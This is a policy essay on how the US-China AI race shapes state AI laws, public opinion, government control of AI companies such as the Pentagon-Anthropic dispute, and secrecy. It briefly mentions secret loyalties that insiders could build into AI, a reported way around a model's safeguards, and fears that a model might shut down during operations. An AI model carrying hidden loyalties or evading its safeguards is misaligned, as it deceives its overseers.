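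The first target was a 2024 Colorado law that required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the suit. The AI race was only part of the public case against the law. Mekelburg's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* quotes a warning about America's position as "the global AI leader", but the officials in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) mostly attacked the law as "woke". The administration might well have joined the suit for that reason even if America had no rival in AI.

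Colorado agreed not to enforce its AI law against xAI until the court ruled on a request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The court had not ruled when the governor signed a narrower replacement on May 14. The new law, which takes effect in January 2027, will require companies to tell people when AI helps make an important decision about them and to explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complains that it drops many of the old law's safety and testing requirements. Federal pressure only partly explains the change, since industry had attacked the original law from the start and the state had already delayed it.

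In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power.

Congress has moved back towards a compromise. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the ten-year ban, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that paired federal rules for frontier developers with a three-year override of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal plan so far but opposed passing it as written, because it would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating" AI model development, and no court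 has interpreted that phrase.

They then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's revision of November 19 would let any stricter state law stand. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. At the end of November 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding the states' AI laws, and the administration had not won a court ruling against any of them.

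The race argument has so far done little to reduce the states' formal power. Its clearest effect is that state legislatures now write AI laws knowing that the federal government may sue or withhold money.

### Whether fear makes people give up liberties

The Senate is an unusual audience, and most evidence about the wider public comes from research on terrorism. For *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (2004), Darren Davis and Brian Silver surveyed 1,448 American adults between November 2001 and January 2002, just after the September 11 attacks. Each question asked people to choose between a statement favouring freedom and one favouring security. On the most general question, 45% thought it would be necessary to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism, and 55% wanted to preserve freedom even at some risk.

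People who felt more threatened were more willing to give up liberties, but people who distrusted the government were reluctant to do so however threatened they felt. A single survey cannot prove that the fear caused the willingness. In Davis's later surveys, reported in *Negative Liberty* (2007), Americans stayed afraid of terrorism over the following years, but their trust in the government collapsed and their support for civil liberties recovered. If AI follows the same pattern, fear alone will not persuade the public to give up liberties to a government it no longer trusts.

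Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) reports a June 2018 experiment that tested messages about an AI race on 2,000 American adults. Everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read a short article that either urged heavy investment to stay ahead, warned that the race could cause a catastrophic war, or appealed to the common good of humanity. The warning of war lowered agreement with more spending on military AI by 27%, while the other two messages had little effect.

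The experiment's comparison group had also read about a race, so the experiment could not measure the effect of the race story itself. Its questions covered military spending and cooperation with China, not liberties or safeguards. No published experiment appears to have tested whether the race story makes people accept weaker safety rules, more surveillance or less oversight.

Polling suggests that such a trade would be unpopular. In spring 2025 Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 American adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that Schmidt chairs and that has warned of falling behind China. It found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. However, the only downside given in the question was slower development, and people might answer differently if the downside were defeat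 by China.

### When each side drops its guard

Public opinion will not protect safeguards if leaders on both sides believe that each month of extra speed adds more to national security than oversight could. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". A side that acted on it alone might gain a lead. But if both sides speed up by the same amount, neither improves its odds and everyone faces more danger, so in the formula for the expected value of the future, p stays the same and c rises.

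Abiri accepts the goal of national security but argues that sacrificing regulation fails to serve it. The sacrifice makes sense only if a lead lasts, if regulation slows innovation, and if the resulting speed makes a country safer overall. Against the first assumption, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Against the second, he credits environmental rules with helping to create carmakers such as Tesla and BYD. Against the third, he argues that weaker oversight would spread tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and leave nobody able to control AGI.

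The first of these points is weaker than it looks. The gap has not closed since, and if AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months may grow before the rival can copy the leader's work. The comparison with cars is also loose, because a carmaker that redesigns its engines does not risk a competitor gaining a decisive advantage first. Abiri's third argument, that an American lead would not protect Americans from a dangerous American system, is the strongest because it holds whether or not the lead lasts.

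The National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, thinks agreed rules are the greater danger (NIPP, 2026). It argues that American courts would make American companies obey the rules, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that its own members did not. Slowing everyone would also help whoever is behind. The Soviet Union set a bad precedent when it signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme in breach of it. But the objection applies to treaties that nobody can verify, and it gives the United States no reason to drop rules that protect its citizens from its own companies.

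There is little evidence that China is relaxing its AI safeguards in response. Its AI+ Initiative, the main blueprint for its AI policy, does not mention AGI, and its regulators have tightened data protection in recent years. There is, however, a sign of pressure to relax safeguards. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by announcing a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai told Sacks that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a collection of Cambridge essays whose contributors fear that the race narrative could become self-fulfilling in this way.

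### Security fears that bring stricter rules

Fear for national security can also lead to more regulation. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks. Bullock recounts that an administration that had dismissed such risks for months then had the National Security Agency oversee voluntary testing of frontier models before release, and even considered compulsory licences. Trahan said Mythos had persuaded her to support a federal bill. These measures responded mainly to what the technology could do, so slower AI development might also have prompted them, but later.

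Stricter controls can still be disorderly. On June 12 the administration used export-control powers to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5, a model of the same class, and the company had to withdraw it from the public. Whether or not the danger justified the ban, Bullock objects that officials improvised it from legally doubtful powers and gave the company no due process. The ban was a safety measure, and it also fits the fourth step of securitization better than anything in the fight over state laws.

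A different kind of security claim could support restraint. Buzan and Wæver later used the term "macrosecuritization" for claims about threats to something larger than a single state, such as humanity. If loss of control over AI threatens everyone, rivals need to hold back together, and an American who asks for a slower pace is no longer helping China. The political scientist Nathan Sears argues in *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023) that such claims often fail because great powers tend to treat the same danger as a threat to the nation, and that view prevails. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but neither it nor the Soviet Union would trust the other to go first, and both built arsenals.

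AI has already produced a small version of this contest. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders appeared in Washington with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI regulation. The head of the American Edge Project said lawmakers like him were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Within about a week, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

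## How a race draws AI companies under state control

Private companies build and own nearly all of America's frontier AI, so a government that sees AI as a matter of national survival has to gain influence over it through contracts, regulation, purchase or force. Under soft nationalization, the state gains more control over these companies while their owners stay the same. This affects the value premium because it changes who wins. A victory by several companies competing under the law may be worth more or less than one by the same companies under a president's direction.

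### From reporting duties to ownership

State control comes in degrees, which differ mainly in who makes the final decision.

| Form of control | What the state gets | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Safety-test results and details of large computing clusters | The company, with officials watching |
| Release approval | The power to delay, limit or refuse a release | The agency that gives approval |
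| Priority access | First use of models and computing power, sometimes on terms the company dislikes | The military or intelligence agency for its own uses, the company for the rest |
| Shareholding | A share of profits, and perhaps votes or a board seat | Management, unless the state's votes can overrule it |
| Ownership | The whole company | Whoever the government appoints |

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an analysis from June 2026, predicts that Washington will extend its control over AI companies in stages. In the first, "visibility", companies would report on their models, incidents and computing clusters. In the second, "conditional permission", officials would gain a say over dangerous capabilities and over who may use a model. In the third, "operational integration", companies would develop classified versions of their models, depend on defence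 contracts and receive priority for chips and electricity. The state would seize a company only if these measures failed or a crisis struck. A takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation, intellectual property and the Constitution (in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War). Leaving a company private but dependent on the state, as defence contractors are, would raise fewer.

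The Cairo Review names four events that could push Washington towards the later stages:

- a model crosses a widely recognised threshold, for example by making biological engineering much easier
- regulators learn too late about a major training run or a jump in capability
- the military comes to depend on frontier models
- a geopolitical shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough

Only the last of these requires a rival. A government with no foreign rival would still worry about a model that helps people make pathogens, and would want to know about it in time to act. Military dependence is a mixed case, since armed forces would adopt useful AI anyway, but less urgently if no opponent were doing the same.

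State control sometimes loosens. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require developers of powerful models to report their safety-test results. As Mondaq notes, the Trump administration revoked the order on its first day. By 2026 companies were voluntarily submitting models for government testing.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military users had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in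 the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to stop it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and on surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

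Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

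Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within days, agencies from the Treasury to NASA were cutting off access.

Neither man mentioned China in his announcement. Both presented the dispute as one over command, arguing that elected leaders rather than "unelected tech executives" should decide how the military fights. The Pentagon added in its four-page justification that Anthropic had become hostile and might tamper with its model during operations. A government with no rival in AI could have made the same objections to a supplier's conditions.

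Competition between American companies mattered. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon. When several companies are racing each other, the state can punish one that refuses and buy from another. This is at least partly an effect of racing, although the race is between American companies.

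Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities.

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco. The law at issue covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised the government in the press. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process. She also cited an email in which a Pentagon official told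 Anthropic, the day after the formal designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

Lin struck down the designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government's lawyers had already backed away from Hegseth's order. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

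The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. In April it had declined to suspend the designation, citing "an active military conflict". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at a hearing in May, two judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor were enough to justify the designation. On September 25, those two judges formed the majority in a 2-1 ruling that upheld it. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the danger that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an operation, and it rejected the claim of retaliation.

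On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would take the case. Morse points out that in three major cases since 2018, the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

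Under the current rulings, Anthropic remains barred from military contracts, but the wider bans are no longer in force. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but it is unsettled how heavily the government may penalize a company for refusing its demands. A company that would lose only one customer can still refuse, but Anthropic estimates its own loss at billions of dollars.

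### Early access, Fable 5 and talk of shares

While the lawsuits continued, the administration set up a voluntary arrangement for seeing new models early, prompted by Mythos, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Trump postponed signing an executive order planned for May 21, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly did this after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the order Trump signed on June 2 allows 30.

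Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered". Pillsbury, a law firm, explains that the 30 days end when the developer releases such a model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. Officials gain knowledge and time to protect their own systems, but companies need no licence, may decline to take part, and still choose their release dates. In practice, companies may have less choice. The Cairo Review relays reports that several AI executives believe the government now expects early access and constant consultation about major launches.

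The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists three aims for the order: to improve cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure, and maintain American leadership in AI. The third aim worked against the other two. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the withdrawal of the earlier version to concern that it could hinder American competitiveness. If so, the race reduced the state's control in this case by shortening a 90-day period to 30 days.

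Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration used much blunter powers to impose the ban that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, its public version of Mythos 5. Officials believed they had learned of a way around the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic, but gave no evidence or specifics. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted them, so a company that both invests in Anthropic and develops its own AI helped prompt the state's decision. Anthropic said the flaw was limited and did not justify such broad restrictions. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) reported that the dispute ended on June 30.

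The stated reason for the ban was safety. The Cairo Review allows that officials may have had classified information about Chinese access to Mythos, but doubts that this was the main reason. The rivalry with China is easier to see in how Washington imposed the ban. It has used export controls for years to keep advanced chips from China, and the same kind of power let it restrict an American company's product overnight. The Cairo Review also finds that nobody had decided beforehand who had the authority to hold back a model. AI companies, cloud providers, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised the process.

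Early in June Trump also showed interest in the government owning shares in the leading AI companies. His administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn went further, referring to "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets that phrase as early contingency planning, and does not report Trump giving a national-security reason for wanting shares. A small stake without votes would give the state little control. But the government tests, regulates and buys from these companies, and a stake would give it a financial interest in their success, when delaying a release seldom benefits shareholders.

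The accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 29 is the mildest of these measures. Anthropic signed it four days after losing in the appeals court. Reuters reported in December that the six had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. These safety commitments leave most decisions with the companies, which suits a president who wants to press ahead.

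American officials in 2026 seldom gave rivalry with China as their reason for taking control of AI companies, and for the June order it was a reason to take less control. But officials' stated reasons are weak evidence of their motives. Lin concluded that the Pentagon's security argument was a cover for its wish to make an example of Anthropic. Rivalry may also have contributed earlier, by making frontier models so valuable to the military that it would no longer accept a supplier's refusal. Still, the Fable 5 ban and much of the Pentagon dispute could have happened without a race with China, so most of the harm they did should not be counted in d, the decline that racing causes.

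### Merging the Western projects into one

A government determined to win could merge its companies' AI efforts into a single national project, like the Manhattan Project-style programme a congressional commission recommended in 2024. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine the idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

A merger would end the race among Western companies, but Hadshar and Davidson think this might reduce racing less than it seems, because teams inside one project can compete and regulation could ease a race between several projects. Competition is also useful because rivals inspect each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

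Merging the American AI projects could lengthen or shorten the country's lead over China. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen it, which would give the United States more time to slow down between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Hadshar and Davidson think a pause would be most valuable. But China might respond by merging its own projects, by trying harder to steal the American model, or even by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the American project. And a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically harder to pause, however far ahead it was.

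Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power at home. Few people outside the merged project would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, including any secret loyalties that insiders had built into the AI. The project would have no competitors forcing it to sell its best models, so the public would have less access to advanced AI. It would also be closer to the executive, because it would not have to share the president's attention with competing companies.

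Good design could reduce these dangers. For example, the government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or ban the project from political lobbying. But a government can reverse these policies, whereas a company with competitors has to sell its products to survive.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the overall effect of centralising is very unclear, and their tentative best guess is that it is "probably net bad". They ask whether to prefer a world in which the United States is more likely to beat China but also more likely to become a dictatorship. In the earlier worked example, a win by side A is worth 100 and a win by its rival is worth 40. If a merger raises A's chance of winning from 75% to 80%, it adds 0.05 × 60 = 3 points. If the merger also adds a chance q that a victorious A becomes as bad as its rival, it subtracts 0.80 × 60 × q, or 48q,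 so the gain disappears when q is about 6%. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a merger would improve America's odds significantly. If they are right, an even smaller risk of dictatorship would outweigh the benefit.

The best reply is that merging the American companies could make catastrophe less likely. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each extra team adds to the danger. With μ at 0.5 and enmity at 0.6, the chance of disaster rises from the 58% given earlier for two teams to about 86% for six (say, five American companies and one Chinese project). This overstates the benefit of merging, since American companies presumably fear each other's success less than they fear China's. But even an effect a third as large could matter more than the danger of dictatorship.

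Advocates of a single project can also reply that power will concentrate anyway. If AI that improves itself lets one company leave the others behind, the choice is between a public monopoly and a private one, and Hadshar and Davidson accept that a merger would then concentrate power less than it would if the companies stayed close together. They can also argue that a government project would be more secure, because it could use protections that companies lack. This argument is less persuasive, since the government could offer the same protections to several companies, and one large project would attract more determined spies.

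Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has since strengthened their worry about the executive branch. Anthropic could refuse Hegseth because it had other customers, and could challenge him in court because it was a separate company. A division of a single national project could have done neither, and its staff could only have resigned.

### State takeovers in simulated races

No country has yet merged its frontier AI companies, so researchers have used role-playing games to explore when governments might do so. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players act as the American and Chinese governments and as companies such as Microsoft or Baidu, competing for computing power, data and researchers as they try to develop radically transformative AI.

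In most games, the states raced through companies, by funding them, buying from them or forming partnerships with them. In what the paper calls "a large minority", the two states competed directly. Competing directly often required nationalisation (a term the paper uses broadly, to include public-private partnerships), because the companies were better at AI research than the states. Full nationalisation was easier for the Chinese side, and partnerships were easier for the American one.

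In these games, governments also used the same measures to slow the race. Cooperation on safety usually happened only when they intervened through partnerships or nationalisation. When neither state intervened much, American companies tended to pull ahead but often neglected safety, which sometimes provoked a violent response from China.

The evidence is thin. It consists of what three facilitators recalled in structured interviews, and they give no exact count of nationalisations. They also influenced the result by writing the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. The main players were all governments or companies, so the games cannot show how courts, legislatures or employees would resist a takeover. There were also no games without a race for comparison, so the results cannot separate the effect of racing from that of the technology.

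### Whether the state should have the power to decide

The case for state control begins with accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of OpenAI. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that the military should not have to rely on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

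Private companies also have weaknesses that a state could correct. They have to defend their models against foreign intelligence services. In the simulated races described by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. If superintelligence arrives and is left in private hands, a few executives could hold more power than any elected official, and a supporter of democracy has no reason to prefer that.

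These are good arguments for democratic control, but in 2026 the executive's power grew instead. The president or his officials ordered the ban on Anthropic, the supply chain designation, the Fable 5 restriction and the early-access scheme, and Congress passed no law to govern any of them. Voters also can't easily judge some of this power, because the tests that determine which models are "covered" are classified.

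The two uses that Anthropic refused, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, matter a great deal for the value premium. They are how AI would bring about the repression that Anthropic warns of in its own case for racing. The Pentagon had not announced a plan for either, and it asked only for lawful uses. But lawfulness is a weak limit if, as Anthropic argued, existing law does not anticipate what AI makes possible. A supplier's refusal is also a weak limit, because it binds only that supplier, and the Pentagon had others.

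The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because much depends on how the state takes control. A law that requires safety tests and lets companies appeal can make them accountable to the public without giving one person command of the technology. An order that officials improvise in a crisis protects the public much less. The Cairo Review expects soft nationalization to advance through responses to particular crises rather than through legislation. A race makes that more likely, since dangerous models arrive sooner and legislators have less time to write rules for them. This is probably the race's largest effect on state control, and it can occur even when no official mentions China.

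### How China steers without seizing

The Chinese government can already influence AI companies through model registration, data rules, cybersecurity reviews, government purchasing, partnerships with state-owned firms and the allocation of computing power. These give it so many ways to direct companies that it has little need to own them. Americans often assume that Beijing could nationalise its AI companies overnight, which is mostly misleading according to the Cairo Review.

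Seizing the companies could also destroy what makes them useful. China's frontier developers depend on elite engineers, commercial customers and the freedom to experiment. A nationalised developer that lost its best researchers might fall behind even with more computing power. A 2025 law therefore reaffirms the place of private firms in the economy, while Beijing builds computing infrastructure and sets standards.

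The Cairo Review lists conditions that could lead Beijing to do more:

- an indispensable company resists state guidance
- AI causes a serious safety or political incident
- a confrontation over Taiwan breaks out
- American developers cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on companies that do not share the state's aims
- companies move their computing abroad, beyond Beijing's control

Even then, it expects tighter licensing and a larger role for the Party before any expropriation.

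On this account, China is further from formally nationalising its AI companies than many Americans think. Its government directs them more closely than the American government does in ordinary times, but the American government is more likely to intervene suddenly. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved with their country's military, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China. This comparison may be misleading, because China discloses far less about its armed forces. American companies can also challenge their government in court in a way that would be hard to imagine in China. Anthropic sued the American defence department over a national security matter and won in one of two courts.

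The American and Chinese systems may nonetheless push each other towards more state control. Chinese analysts took the Pentagon dispute as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override its security claims, and American analysts often regard Chinese companies as effectively nationalised. Each government can then cite the other's conduct as a reason to increase its own control. American intervention may also help Chinese companies commercially. A foreign business that saw Fable 5 disappear overnight has a reason to choose a Chinese model that it can download and keep, so controls that Washington imposes for security could shrink the lead it wants to protect.

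## How secrecy spreads and what it hides

A government or company that controls powerful AI is less dangerous if outsiders can see how it uses that AI. Racing makes that harder. A lead is worth having only while the rival cannot copy it, so the leader limits who may see its best models and the research behind them. These limits keep out spies, but they also keep out the people most likely to notice an error, a misuse or a crime, including most legislators, judges, journalists and independent scientists, and much of the leader's own staff.

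Officials can classify information to protect a design or to hide a decision. A design secret is something a rival could use, such as the dimensions of a bomb's parts or the weights of an AI model (the files that make up a trained model). A decision secret is something leaders have chosen to do, such as whom they spy on or which risks they have accepted. Design secrets help the preferred side keep its lead. Decision secrets lower the value premium, because voters and courts cannot correct decisions they don't know about. Some secrets are of both kinds. The date of an invasion, for example, is a decision that the enemy could use. To tell which purpose a secret serves, it usually helps to ask whether its keeper fears the reaction of a rival or that of voters and courts.

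### How the atomic bomb became secret by law

Until the 1940s the United States had almost no system for keeping scientific secrets. In *Restricted Data* (2021), the historian Alex Wellerstein describes how it built one. In *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of the book, he says the reasons for secrecy kept changing. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked other scientists to stop publishing on chain reactions so that the Nazis would not learn about them. Later, officials hid the Manhattan Project from Congress so that its members would not shut it down. They paid for it from a secret budget and divided the work so that each person knew only what the job required. After the war the reason became the Soviet threat, and later terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons.

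The wartime secrecy system hid the atomic bomb project from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the laboratory's work to Soviet intelligence. Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021) that Soviet scientists used the material more as a goal and a check on their own results than as a blueprint.

Congress could have relaxed these controls in peacetime. The American plan of 1946 for international control relied on guarding nuclear materials rather than on secrecy. But in April of that year a congressional committee added a drastic secrecy clause to the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act, according to *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data. Wellerstein thinks that about three people wrote the clause. It covers "restricted data", which includes information about nuclear weapons, the materials that fuel them and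 nuclear energy. Such information is "born classified", or secret from the moment someone produces it, without any official having to classify it. Quist notes in *Security Classification of Information* that this act and its 1954 successor are the only American statutes that set up a programme to restrict the spread of information.

The rule made restricted data secret by default, so someone has to make the case for releasing it, whereas elsewhere in government an official has to decide to make a document secret. The government's own history of the bomb, published in August 1945, had said that most of the information needed to develop it was available from unclassified sources.

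A secrecy system also needs rules about whom to trust, and officials can use those rules to remove critics. In 1949 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. *A Culture of Secrecy*, part of an appendix to a 1997 federal report, recounts that in December 1953 President Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and secret data. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance that month, and in June 1954 it voted 4 to 1 against restoring it. The commission had some security grounds, since Oppenheimer had associated with Communists and admitted lying to security officers, but the charges also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Without a clearance, he could not see the facts behind the government's nuclear policy and so could no longer advise on it. In 2022, 55 years after his death, the Energy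 Department cancelled the decision after finding the process unfair.

### What officials hid behind the bomb

From 1945, doctors working for the Manhattan Project injected hospital patients with plutonium to study how the body retains it. In December 1946, one of the project's medical directors recommended releasing a report on two of the patients because it contained nothing the secrecy rules protected. The new Atomic Energy Commission refused. A declassification officer explained in February 1947 that the report might expose the government to "a devastating lawsuit" and that the public would react badly to its coldly scientific tone. ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction*, a chapter by the federal committee that investigated human radiation experiments in the 1990s, quotes the officer's explanation.

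That summer the directors of two divisions at Argonne National Laboratory said that releasing the report would not harm the national interest, but the commission again refused to release it. The commission had meanwhile told its researchers that experiments on people must offer the patient some hope of benefit and have the patient's documented consent. All seventeen injections made before then broke both rules. The commission would declassify only experiments that had met its new standards, so the public could not read about the ones that had not. A fuller report, whose data became the basis for plutonium safety procedures, was not public until 1971.

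AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes ACHRE's later conclusion that the radiation had probably done less damage than the secrecy and the dishonesty that followed it.

Courts can in principle catch this kind of abuse, but in 1953 the Supreme Court declined to check for it. Three civilians had died when a military plane crashed on a test flight in 1948, and their widows sued for compensation. The government refused to hand over the accident report, claiming that it contained military secrets. The law professor Sudha Setty explains in the roundtable by Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues that the court accepted this claim without letting even the trial judge read the report in private. The report, which the government declassified in the 1990s, contained no such secrets, but it did contain evidence that the plane lacked standard safeguards, as the widows had alleged.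 An appeals court decided in 2005 that the government had not committed fraud. Courts have since used the same privilege to withhold secrets as grounds for dismissing lawsuits over torture.

Rivalry with the Soviet Union made it easier for officials to hide the injections and the state of the plane. It gave them a classification system that few people dared to question, and judges who were afraid of weakening the country at what the Supreme Court called "a time of vigorous preparation for national defense". The secrets themselves had nothing to do with the race, and the officials wanted to avoid lawsuits, as officials in any country do, with or without a rival.

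### Secrets that outlived their purpose

In 1997 a commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reviewed the whole American secrecy system. It did not want to abolish secrecy, which it credited with protecting Allied codebreaking in the Second World War, the development of spy planes and the diplomacy before President Nixon's visit to China. But it found that officials also used secrecy to gain power over other parts of government. Government Executive's *Panel* (1997) quotes the commission as writing that federal secrets "are whatever anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret". Forty years before this review, another commission had described American security rules as a costly tangle of "temporary" measures against Soviet agents. Many of those measures were still in force six years after the Soviet Union collapsed. Government and industry spent over $5.6 billion on protecting classified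 information in 1995.

Wellerstein persuasively explains to D'Agostino how secrecy spreads without anyone acting badly. When an official is asked to release one technical fact, the likely benefit is small, perhaps some help to a few physicists, while the worst case is that it helps a hostile state build a bomb. Waiting a few years looks sensible. Thousands of officials make the same choice, creating a huge store of mostly unimportant secrets. Outsiders then assume they know too little to have an opinion, even on subjects with plenty of public information, such as the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike. Wellerstein believes this silence helped the American stockpile grow as large as it did.

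Secrecy also did little to stop outsiders from working out many of the secrets. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) recounts how Howard Morland, a journalist with little training in physics, worked out the central idea of the hydrogen bomb in 1979 from interviews and encyclopedia articles.

Reformers have mostly agreed on the remedy. The National Academies' *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) recommended "high fences around narrow areas", meaning strict protection for a few things and much less for the rest. The Moynihan Commission wanted Congress to govern classification by law. According to RCFP, a press-freedom group, the commission also proposed that most secrets expire after 10 years unless an agency renewed them, and nearly all after 30. Twenty years later, a former adviser to the commission told Congress, in testimony that Unredacted published,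 that most of the commission's recommendations had never been carried out. Wellerstein's lesson for current arguments about secrecy in other fields, including AI, is that secrecy systems are easier to create than to undo.

### AI models that only their makers use

Private companies hold most of the secrets in AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines internal deployment, which means making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Every new model goes through a period of internal deployment, but how long it lasts and what the company does with the model during it can vary.

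Stix and colleagues argue that competition will lead companies to keep new models to themselves for longer. The most valuable job a company can give an advanced model is AI research, so a company that is ahead can use its best model to get further ahead. Selling access to that model brings in money, but it also shows competitors what is possible and may give them a tool for catching up. At some point the company may do better by selling older models and keeping the newest for itself, in some cases for as long as it uses them.

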